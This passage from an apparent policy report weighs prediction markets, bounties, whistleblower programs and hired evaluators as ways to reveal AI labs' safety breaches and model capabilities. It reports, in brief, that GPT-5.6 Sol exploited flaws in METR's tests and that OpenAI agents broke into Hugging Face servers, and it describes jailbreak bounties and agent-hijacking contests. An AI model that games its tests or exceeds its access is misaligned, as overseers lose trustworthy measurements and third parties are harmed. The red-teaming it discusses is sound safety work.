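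The Google engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes a *Wired* report of their three arguments: that bets on search rankings are not swaps, that US law does not apply to a foreigner using a foreign platform, and that the rankings had no commercial value to Google. An engineer who worked in California and traded on a US exchange could not use the second argument.

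The argument about value might help her more, but only against a wire fraud charge. Baker Botts explains that an appeals court in New York ruled in 2025 that confidential information counts as property under that law only if it has commercial value to the company. A record of an unfinished test might be embarrassing but have no commercial value. She could still face the commodities charge, because liability under Rule 180.1 depends on her breach of duty.

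Neither case has produced a verdict. If the courts decide that such contracts are not swaps, the CFTC will lose its clearest basis for prosecuting these trades. The engineer would still have broken her agreement with the lab.

### What employers do about it

OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, a senior executive. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes *Wired*'s account of the message. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades. Semafor reports that the company had recently updated its policy to ban such bets explicitly.

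Other trades may have escaped notice. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The pattern suggests that insiders will trade AI contracts if the profits are large enough, though it doesn't prove that any of the traders worked at OpenAI. The flagged trades concerned product launches and the chief executive's job, and there is no comparable evidence for contracts on safety tests.

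When Semafor asked more than 100 companies, few had explicit rules on prediction markets, but some companies have since added them. Goldman Sachs banned its staff from betting on specific companies, elections, markets, economic data and geopolitics, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms* (2026). The data storage company Seagate named Polymarket and Kalshi in its code of conduct and banned employees from betting on matters related to Seagate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. Such bans apply even to employees who know nothing confidential, so they also exclude people who could have traded lawfully.

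The threat of dismissal should be enough to deter most lab employees from trading on inside knowledge. If losing her job would cost the engineer $250,000 in pay, a 2% chance of getting caught costs her $5,000 on average, more than twice her expected profit. She would also leave a record, because exchanges will soon have to report traders' identities to the CFTC, as the previous section explained.

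### What the sponsor risks

A sponsor that openly invites lab employees to trade would take a legal risk of its own. US commodities law punishes people who willfully help someone else break it, and the lab could sue the sponsor for encouraging its staff to breach their contracts. The two criminal cases target traders, so neither will show how far a sponsor's liability extends. Funding a public market without inviting lab employees to trade is much safer, especially if the exchange bans them. But a grant proposal that says the market will work because insiders will trade could be used as evidence against the sponsor.

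Banning staff from trading makes the practice contract less informative but not useless. A customer could notice that her access began on March 3, while the lab's own report dates its last test to March 9, which means the lab gave her access before it finished testing. She could lawfully trade on that if she hadn't promised secrecy. But a careful lab will rarely leave such public evidence, and the sponsor most needs to hear about careful labs that break their promises.

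### Asking the lab for permission

The lab could remove the problem by consenting, because an employee who trades with permission breaches no duty. Even without consent, the Supreme Court said in *O'Hagan*, an employee who tells the source of the information beforehand that she plans to trade does not deceive it. The engineer could in theory tell her manager her plan and then trade, but the lab would probably fire her right away and could still sue her under state law.

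A sponsor might instead ask labs to sign a general permission. It could cover contracts on the lab's own safety promises, limit each employee to $5,000 and forbid managers from asking who had traded. The exchange would also have to agree, since its own rules may still bar people with influence over the result. A publicly traded lab would also need advice on the securities rules described earlier.

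The practice contract covers a model that the lab has already released, so managers know whether the tests were late before they decide whether to sign. Labs whose tests were late will refuse. The sponsor would learn a little from a refusal, but an honest lab might also refuse because it doesn't want its staff betting on its secrets. Signing before the model exists would work better, if the lab couldn't withdraw later.

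### A market inside the lab

A lab could also run the market internally, with credits that staff exchange for prizes. Suppose it gives each safety employee 5,000 credits and opens a contract on whether the model was released before its tests were complete. An internal auditor checks the records and settles the contract within a month, so the engineer no longer has to worry that nobody will discover the breach. With the same pricing as before, her 5,000 credits are certain to earn her 29,600. An internal market also keeps dangerous technical details inside the lab.

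The weakness of a company market is that the engineer's managers control it. They choose the questions, appoint the auditor and can close the market when a price looks bad. If only six people worked on the late test, managers would suspect those six of causing a sudden jump in the price. Earlier research on company markets found that employees hesitate to bet against their own teams for this reason, and an engineer who has watched colleagues lose their jobs would hesitate more.

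An outside sponsor could improve the design by paying for the prizes in return for some control. For $100,000, it might ask for an outside auditor, an operator who hides traders' names from the lab, and the right to see the closing prices. The deal would in effect publish employees' doubts, so only a fairly confident lab would sign. At most labs, directors are more likely than the public to learn of a problem from an internal market.

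### Government rewards for reporting

The engineer can avoid misappropriation by reporting what she knows to an authority. Whether she receives a reward depends on which law the lab has broken.

Congress set up reward programs at the SEC and the CFTC in 2010. Both pay 10% to 30% of the money collected to a whistleblower who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. In the year to September 2024, the SEC paid about $255 million to 47 people and the CFTC paid more than $42 million to 15. The totals vary a great deal from year to year because a few awards make up much of the money. In 2023, the SEC gave one person $279 million.

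Both agencies keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, with exceptions such as a court proceeding that requires disclosure. The engineer could report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer and would have to identify herself only before receiving an award. If the lab fired her for reporting, she could sue for reinstatement and, under the SEC's program, double back pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this SEC protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC itself, so she would have less protection if she told her manager first.

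The engineer can get a reward only if the lab has broken a law that one of these agencies enforces, and releasing a model early doesn't break securities or commodities law. But if the lab told investors it had completed every required test, that could be securities fraud. If the SEC collected $20 million, the engineer would receive between $2 million and $6 million. Even a 2% chance of such a case would be worth $40,000 to $120,000 to her, far more than she could expect from trading. She would probably get no reward if the lab had told investors nothing about its tests.

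The programs could easily pay someone for exposing a trader but nothing for exposing a lab. Returning Spagnuolo's alleged $1.2 million in profits would pass the threshold for an award, and a colleague whose tip led to it could collect $120,000 to $360,000.

Labs also can't lawfully use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting the SEC. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the agency that OpenAI's agreements did this and made employees give up their right to rewards. OpenAI said its policies preserved employees' rights to make protected disclosures. Federal trade secrets law also protects people, such as the engineer, who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

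### Protection without payment

California's SB 53 fits her case best, because skipping a test promised in the lab's safety framework can itself be a violation. The law bans retaliation against employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and report such a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It also protects them if they report activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if no rule forbids those activities. A safety tester should qualify, but a salesperson who saw the same records would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

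SB 53 also requires large labs to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The lab must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell its directors about reports at least once a quarter. An employee who proves retaliation can recover her legal fees.

She gets no share of any penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not meet the federal threshold even if California copied the federal programs. Without that threshold, a 30% reward would be worth up to $300,000, three times the sponsor's whole budget.

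The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to employees and contractors across the country. It would cover reports of security lapses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. People who suffer retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, but the bill would not pay rewards for reporting. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

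In the European Union, the AI Office has run a secure channel for anonymous reports about AI models since November 2025. EU rules against retaliation have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. In some circumstances they also protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. These rules could protect an engineer in Paris, but they would be hard to enforce against the American employer of her colleague in San Francisco, who can also use the channel. The EU rules don't require member states to pay rewards.

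### A reward funded by the sponsor

A private sponsor could fill the gap by promising, say, $100,000 to the first person whose report to the attorney general leads to a public finding that the lab released the model early. If the engineer thinks her report has an 80% chance of leading to that finding, the offer is worth an expected $80,000 to her, and she doesn't have to stake any money. Trading and then reporting would earn her an expected $22,700 and put $5,000 at risk.

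The precedents for private rewards are not encouraging. In 2015 WikiLeaks sought pledges for a $100,000 reward for the secret text of a Pacific trade agreement. An offer like that pays for a leak, so it could expose both the payer and the leaker to a lawsuit. Paying only for reports to an authority is safer, but the lab's lawyers would tell any court that the witness stood to gain $100,000 from the outcome, and federal law restricts payments for testimony. The sponsor would need legal advice on the wording of the offer before announcing it.

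It could also pay for help instead of results. At $500 an hour, $100,000 buys 200 hours of a lawyer's time, which could be enough to help several employees report anonymously. The nonprofit Psst.org offers a related service, an encrypted "digital safe" where workers can deposit information and learn whether others have raised similar concerns. This may help if one engineer knows when the test finished and another knows when the lab approved the release.

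### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Employees weighing these choices will have in mind OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which was reported in October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

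In its first statement, OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). After the researchers published a letter on October 8, the company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what each person did.

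The researchers give a different account. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their letter, the three say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they deny leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

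Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if an employee broke a real rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI on a point that holds in either case. California law protects people who disclose information to the government or within their company, but Bullock knows of no law that protects disclosure to a private safety group, and he said the law probably shouldn't protect it.

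The engineer should therefore be careful about sending her records to an independent evaluator, even one that works with the lab. The attorney general is a safer recipient and may be interested in them. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office had just sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks.

### The engineer's choices compared

The table assumes that she has $5,000 to trade with and that the lab has broken its safety framework.

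| Route | Legal position | Payment | Speed | Anonymity | What she delivers | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade on a public market | Probably fraud without the lab's consent | $1,900 expected, $29,600 at most | Price moves at once, payment may take years | Weak on a registered exchange | A higher price | Everyone, but without the reason |
| Trade on an internal market | Lawful if the lab sets it up properly | Prizes | About a month | Weak in a small team | A higher price | Staff and directors |
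| Use the lab's internal channel | Protected | None | Monthly updates | The law requires an anonymous option | Records and testimony | Managers and directors |
| Report to the attorney general | Protected | None | Months or years | Possible, but the lab may guess | Records and testimony | Officials, then the public if they act |
| Report to the SEC | Protected | 10–30% of large sanctions, if the lab misled investors | Usually years | Strong if she uses a lawyer | Records and testimony | Officials, then the public if they act |
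| Tell a safety group or the press | Little protection, may breach her contract | Usually none | Days or weeks | Depends on the recipient | Records and testimony | The group or the public |

A market responds quickly, but an engineer who trades in it provides almost nothing that others can check. Readers can't tell from a price of 20 cents whether a breach is likely or just easy to discover; a dated test log would show them which.

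This engineer should probably see a lawyer and then report to the attorney general, and also to the SEC if the lab misled investors. She would give up a small, risky profit but keep her legal protection. She should not trade beforehand, because that would give the lab a good reason to dismiss her, and she could lose an SEC award if she were convicted of a related offense.

Better reporting also makes the market more useful. If traders see a 50% chance of a breach, and legal help for employees raises the chance that a breach would be discovered from 20% to 60%, the practice contract's price will rise from 10 cents to 30 cents. A reader who takes that price as the chance of a breach will then underestimate it by 20 percentage points instead of 40. A sponsor might therefore get more accurate prices by spending part of its budget on legal help for employees.

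### Whether insider trading helps the public

Some economists think the law is wrong to forbid such trades. In 1966 the legal scholar Henry Manne argued that insider trading moves share prices towards their correct value sooner. His argument looks stronger for a subsidized market on AI safety. Ordinary markets need protection from insiders because they take money from people who don't know they are at a disadvantage, and who may then stop trading. In a subsidized market, most of the insider's profit comes from a sponsor who has agreed to lose it. A lab also has no obvious right to keep it secret when it breaks a public promise.

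Miller rejects this view. According to FindKnowDo's *New CFTC Enforcement Director to Focus on Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, he called it a "myth" that the law allows or encourages insider trading in prediction markets and said that the anti-fraud rules apply in full. That answers the legal question but doesn't show that the trades do harm.

The better reply is that if any engineer can earn money from a test result, managers have a reason to show results to fewer engineers. Some dangers would then go unnoticed because the people who could have recognized them never saw the data. Evaluators such as METR would also find it harder to get access. This harm could easily outweigh the benefit of a slightly more accurate market price, and it would fall on labs that had done nothing wrong.

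Insiders may also delay a warning to profit from it, for example if they expect the sponsor to raise the subsidy soon. And a rule that allowed insider trading would let them trade on any secret, including the design of a model or a flaw in the lab's security.

Supporters could propose a narrow exception for trades based on evidence of lawbreaking. But the engineer would have to decide, before any court had ruled, whether the lab had broken the law. If she was wrong, she would have committed fraud, whereas SB 53 protects her if she makes a mistaken report that she had reasonable cause to believe. Her trade also wouldn't give the authorities any documents. A state reward for proven violations would pay her for the same knowledge and require her to hand over the evidence.

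## Outside researchers: market profits or bounties

An outside researcher has more freedom than the lab's engineer because she owns the results of her own tests. Suppose she can spend $50,000 on a test that will show for certain whether the named model can complete the network-attack exercise, and traders put the chance that it can at 5%. A sponsor that wants her answer could subsidize the capability contract and let her trade on it, offer a bounty (a payment announced in advance for showing a defined flaw or capability), or hire her.

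### How a bounty works

Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws, and AI labs have copied most of the terms. Anthropic's terms, published in May 2026, are an example. They list which products and kinds of flaw count. Researchers must send steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Anthropic decides whether the flaw is real, and asks researchers to tell nobody else about it until they receive written confirmation. In return, it promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its own judgement, acted in good faith.

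That program covers Anthropic's code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Labs have mostly bought jailbreaks through separate programs.

### What AI bounties have found

Anthropic's early jailbreak bounties show that a modest prize can attract a lot of work. In a program whose results it published in February 2025, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make a guarded Claude model answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

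A public challenge on a later version of the safeguards ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. HackerOne, which helped run it, reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams, one of them using a universal jailbreak, passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. Later that year Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released.

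OpenAI's bounties on biological misuse reveal much less. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks (OpenAI 2025). It repeated the offer for GPT-5 a month later (OpenAI 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI made the program permanent and raised the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI 2026).

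Researchers must apply to join these programs and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The GPT-5.5 agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message, so a participant can't tell the public whether she broke the safeguards or how long it took. She couldn't lawfully trade on the result either. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports what hired testers and AISI found but gives no results from the biological bounties.

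OpenAI also runs two broader programs. Its security bounty had rewarded reports of 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the November increase in that program's top payout. In March, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty that excludes jailbreaks but covers attacks such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026).

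The British and American governments have taken part through contests. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) and AISI invited people to make 22 AI models break their rules in 44 specified ways. According to Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, nearly 2,000 people took part. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and won $171,800. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sponsors and experts from the British and American institutes as judges.

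NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes another Gray Swan contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company's largest contest so far opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from four AI developers. Gray Swan also holds private contests for labs, sometimes on models without safeguards, but the participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

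These prizes were small for the amount of work they attracted. The AISI contest cost about 10 cents per attempt, or $86 per participant. If someone had won Anthropic's $15,000, it would have come to less than $5 per hour worked. Many participants must have had other motives, such as fun, practice or reputation.

That helps a sponsor more when a test needs only one clever person for an evening than when it needs $50,000 of labor and computing. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks fewer people are able and willing to test the newest systems, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. These programs also paid people to get past safeguards or hijack agents, whereas the capability contract concerns what a model can do without safeguards.

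### The same test paid for in three ways

For the researcher to break even on average, a bounty must pay her $1 million, because she has only a 5% chance of winning it. The market needs the $755,000 loss cap calculated earlier. The table compares both with a contract that pays her fee whatever she finds.

| | Market | Bounty | Fixed-fee contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the sponsor must reserve | $755,000 | $1 million | $50,000 |
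| Sponsor's average cost | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Researcher's net gain if the model succeeds | $705,000 | $950,000 | $0 |
| Researcher's net loss if it fails | $37,100 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Money she must have besides the cost of the test | About $1 million | None | None |
| What the sponsor receives | A price | The method, if the model succeeds | A full report either way |

A sponsor with $100,000 can hire the researcher to run the test for $50,000. If the sponsor offers the $100,000 as a bounty instead, the test is worthwhile for her only if the model has at least a 50% chance of succeeding. Using the money to subsidize a market lowers that threshold to about 30%, because a market also pays something for a negative result.

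A sponsor that couldn't afford to pay a large bounty could insure it, as golf tournaments insure their hole-in-one prizes. An insurer that agreed with the 5% estimate might cover a $1 million bounty for somewhat more than $50,000. But the insurer would have to assess the danger for itself, and it would worry that the sponsor knew something it didn't.

The bounty can pay the researcher as soon as a judge has repeated her demonstration, whereas the capability contract pays only after AISI or CAISI publishes its own test. If there is a 50% chance that neither publishes one, the sponsor would need a $1.5 million cap to make up for the refunds, although its average cost would stay at $50,000.

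Duplicated work is as much a problem for bounties as for markets. If two equally fast researchers run the same test, the bounty must rise to $2 million for both to break even. A fixed-fee contract avoids this because the sponsor knows whom it has hired. Duplication matters less when testers try different methods, as they did in the contests, because a second person may succeed where the first failed.

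Bounties also attract worthless claims. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into public and private schemes. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) notes that the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026. If a sponsor received 1,000 reports and spent half an hour on each at $100 an hour, reviewing them would cost $50,000, as much as the test. Worthless claims are less of a problem in a market, because people who trade on them lose their own money. The bounty platform Cantina applies the same idea by requiring deposits for some submissions.

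### Paying for evidence of safety

A researcher who shows that the model can't complete the exercise earns nothing from the bounty. The $755,000 market pays her $12,900 for the same result, but three-quarters of her expected income still comes from the 5% chance of finding that the model is dangerous.

The balance changes when people already think the model is dangerous. Suppose rumors have convinced most people of this, and the market opens at an 80% chance that the model can complete the exercise. With a $100,000 cap, proof that it can't would earn up to $100,000, and proof that it can would earn up to $13,900. A bounty for demonstrated attacks would still pay nothing for proof that it can't, which is the more surprising result.

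A sponsor could offer a bounty for failed attempts, but anyone can fail, and it is hard to tell a serious attempt from a lazy one. With a market, the sponsor doesn't have to check, because traders who fake an attempt can expect to lose money. In the $755,000 market, someone who pushed the price from 5% to 1% without running the test would lose about $10,400 on average.

An unclaimed bounty is also evidence of safety, if people know how hard others tried to claim it. Suppose the sponsor starts with a 5% estimate that the danger exists, and a serious effort would find it 80% of the time if it does. If the sponsor knows that someone made that effort, the estimate falls to about 1%. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone did, it falls to about 3%. Anthropic's first bounty was useful evidence because the company published the number of participants and the hours they worked. The public can't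 draw the same conclusion from OpenAI's biological bounties, because their terms keep that information secret.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

The sponsor of a bounty has to define the flaw before anyone finds it. If the scope covers only a complete attack, a researcher who finds that the model can finish nine of the attack's ten steps gets nothing for this important finding. In a prediction market, she can trade on that evidence, on a leaked document or on a hunch. The contract must still define the final outcome, but it doesn't have to list the kinds of evidence that could predict it.

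Two judges can disagree widely about the same report, as they did over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of the model, and the US government imposed export rules on it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic told officials that the technique was fairly simple, worked on other models too and did not show a flaw in its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had been shown the report by Anthropic, also thought the government had overreacted.

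When Anthropic re-released Fable 5, it said that no agreed way of grading jailbreaks existed and proposed a five-level scale. A jailbreak's level depends on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. On this scale, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because ordinary scanners now detect the flaw. A bounty that paid by severity might therefore pay a researcher much less for the same demonstration if another lab released a similar model before she submitted her claim. Paying a fixed sum for completing a named exercise avoids this problem.

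Labs also judge claims against their own products. Kovacs, of the news site SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic dismissed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic may well have been right, but it had an interest in rejecting the claim. An outside sponsor could have an independent arbitrator decide, as in the capability contract.

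### Permission to test

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, asked whether governments, charities or philanthropists could offer bounties when developers wouldn't. They can offer bounties, but researchers may need a developer's permission to test its systems. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes that leading labs' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, which exposes researchers to bans and possibly lawsuits. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in 2024 asking for protection.

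A safe harbor is an organization's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard one for AI research in January, covering tests of how a model behaves as well as ordinary security work. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a US Justice Department policy for security researchers. Companies on HackerOne's platform can choose whether to adopt it.

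HackerOne advises companies not to be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's bounty terms reserve that judgement for Anthropic. A researcher who plans to spend $50,000 would want to settle any doubtful points in writing first.

An outside sponsor can't give her this protection. GitHub, for example, warns researchers that its safe harbor doesn't bind anyone else. If the sponsor announces a bounty for a network attack by another company's model, that company can still close her account halfway through the test. She faces the same risk if she trades on a prediction market instead, because the market's sponsor can't authorize the test either.

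Even with legal protection, an outside researcher may be unable to measure what a closed model can do. Anthropic expects Fable 5's safeguards to block bounty hunting and penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission. A failed attack might therefore show only that the safeguards worked. OpenAI gives vetted security workers more access, but only for defensive work on systems they have permission to test. For now, the researcher's test is most practical on a model with downloadable weights, which she can run on her own computers against an invented network.

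### Hiring the researcher

Hiring outside researchers avoids several of these problems, especially when the lab cooperates. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private testing firms more than a month of access. Unlike ordinary attackers, the firms could read the monitoring system's reasoning and see immediately whether the safeguards had flagged a prompt. OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything the firms found.

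AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block those jailbreaks, but AISI expects further testing to find others like them. This result is more useful than an unclaimed bounty because readers learn how much access the testers had and roughly how long they needed.

A hired evaluator can also report that a test didn't work. METR measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone, but the model exploited flaws in the tests so often that METR didn't consider the result reliable. A bounty would have had no category for this finding, and in a market it could have led to a dispute over settlement.

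However, the sponsor must know whom to hire. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom few sponsors would have thought of approaching. Bounties and markets let such people identify themselves. A sponsor could use a small contest to find good testers and then pay them a fee for the serious work. Gray Swan does something close to this when it invites its top performers to join paid projects.

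A fee also gives the researcher less reason to work hard. If she expects the model to fail, she could skip the expensive parts of the test, report a failure, and be right 95% of the time. The sponsor should ask for complete logs and pay someone to repeat a few runs. The contract should also include a right to publish, because a lab that pays for its own evaluation may prefer to keep an embarrassing result private.

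A grant suits work that nobody can specify yet, such as designing a new exercise when models have mastered the old one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report, argued that information about an AI system's weaknesses can be worth buying even if nobody knows how to fix them. Bounties and markets can only reward answers to questions that someone has already written down, so a sponsor that shares this view has to pay for open-ended research in advance.

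### Combining markets with tests

The sponsor could split its $100,000 between a fee and a market. Suppose it paid the researcher $46,450 and set aside the other $53,550 to cover the maximum loss on a market opening at 5%. A perfect test would then earn her an average of $3,550 from trading, enough to cover her remaining costs. People who doubted her work could also trade. Most of her income would come from the fee, so the trading profit would give her a reason to report honestly but little reason to finish the test.

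A sponsor could also use the market price to decide how large a bounty to offer. At a price of 5%, the $50,000 test needs a $1 million prize, and at 20% it needs $250,000. The sponsor would have to set the prize before researchers expected it to use the price this way. Otherwise, they could sell contracts to lower the price and make the prize larger.

In the most ambitious combination, the sponsor uses prices to choose which tests to fund. Suppose ten new models are available, and the sponsor opens a contract on each, tests the model whose contract has the highest price, and refunds the trades on the rest. This would discourage selling by traders who think a model is safe, just as auditing the lab with the highest price would.

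Two tests would solve that problem. A lottery would choose the model for the first test, and only that test would settle a contract. The sponsor would then spend a second $50,000 testing the model with the highest price among the other nine. With a $50,000 loss cap on each contract, the scheme could cost $150,000 in total.

But a lab could then avoid the second test cheaply. If it pushed its own model's price from 5% to 1%, and the model had a 5% chance of succeeding, the lab would lose about $70 on average, because its contract would have only a one-in-ten chance of settling. Even if the lab knew that the model's chance was 60%, it would lose only about $1,600 on average. Other traders might correct the price, but they would gain little by doing so. The sponsor could reserve some of its tests for models that experts choose.

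None of the AI bounties or contests described above let a market price decide what to test. Chen and colleagues came closest to a trial when they simulated a sponsor with one budget for trading and evidence, but their traders were computer programs.

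## What past markets have revealed and how they were manipulated

The two closest precedents for a subsidized market on AI risk, both from 2023, are a small trial of subsidies on Polymarket and a play-money market that revealed an AI safety organization's plans before the organization announced them. Neither tested accuracy properly, so the evidence that markets forecast well comes mainly from markets on company goals, scientific experiments and economic statistics.

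### Subsidies on Polymarket

A forecasting enthusiast with a small grant spent $6,875 on the trial, including $800 for a developer. Nearly all the rest went into a program that posted offers on Polymarket's order book, much like the hybrid in the section on pricing. Americans couldn't legally trade there, so the organizer had to find a collaborator from another country to run the program.

| Question | Subsidy | Program's gain or loss when the organizer reported |
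|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia? | $2,960 | −$2,942 |
| Is the claimed room-temperature superconductor real? | $1,210 | −$938 |
| Will North Korea test a nuclear weapon? | $805 | −$454 |
| Will there be a military intervention in Niger? | $455 | −$28 |
| Will Russia and Ukraine declare a ceasefire? | $305 | −$41 |
| Does GPT-4 have at least 500 billion parameters? | $305 | +$11 |
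| Total | $6,040 | −$4,391 |

The program took part in about $76,000 of trading, or $17 for each dollar it lost. The organizer called the trial a limited success and thought its true effect was larger, because trading attracts more trading. But the trial had no similar unsubsidized questions for comparison, and nobody measured whether the prices became more accurate.

The organizer concluded that a simple program loses heavily when news moves the price. It therefore suits a sponsor that wants a constant forecast of a fast-moving story, but not one that wants to encourage research into a slow-moving question. To encourage research, the organizer suggested paying a professional trader to offer large quantities at regular intervals. However, two-thirds of the loss came from one question about a war, where whoever read the news first could take the program's money. The trial doesn't show what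 would have happened on a question that only research could answer.

Polymarket's priorities were another obstacle. The exchange wanted short questions that might go viral, and it rejected some questions it had earlier accepted. The organizer particularly wanted a market on AI regulation but never got one. A larger subsidy might have been more persuasive.

The GPT-4 question is the most relevant to AI labs, because OpenAI had kept the model's size secret. The contract stood at 41 cents when the organizer reported on it, although many OpenAI employees must have known the answer. The $305 subsidy gave them almost no reason to reveal it.

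### The leak of the AI extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of several leading AI labs had signed it. Ten days earlier, someone who knew a statement was coming had opened three markets on Manifold about whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

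The May market opened at 50%, and traders without inside knowledge soon pushed it down to 10%. So little money was involved that bets worth about $3 in play money made the price jump, and one of the largest traders staked about $1,500 near the end. Several people who had seen or heard about the statement bought yes, and the price rose to around 50%. On the morning of publication, a signatory who had waited for the web page to go live bought at 59% and pushed the price to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

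For most of the final week, the price was far below the insiders' own estimates, because they were hiding what they knew. A few agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply, and some filled the comments with jokes to make the market look like a prank. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he couldn't tell when the statement would appear. He bet against it appearing in May and for June and July, and lost money on May.

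Hiding was profitable because other traders kept selling to the insiders at low prices. An insider in a market with few other traders would gain less from hiding, since fewer people would push the price back down.

CAIS asked the market's creator to delete it. He sold his contracts and passed the request to Manifold, which replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. His attempts to make the market less visible drew more attention to it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, later said that a leak could have forced the organization to publish before its press materials were ready. He thought the market might have improved forecasts of whether a letter would appear but made the public debate worse.

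His objection is strong here because the public would have learned about the statement within days anyway, but it is weaker for a failed safety test that a lab never intends to disclose. But the traders also had little to lose. An engineer who bet real money that her employer had broken a promise could be fired and prosecuted, so the ease of this leak is little evidence of what she would do.

### Contracts on AI releases and rankings

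The suspicious bets before OpenAI launched its browser, described in the section on lab employees, suggest that people with inside knowledge also trade for real money. Those bets came in the 40 hours before the launch, so a sponsor can't use them to judge whether prices on AI contracts are accurate months ahead.

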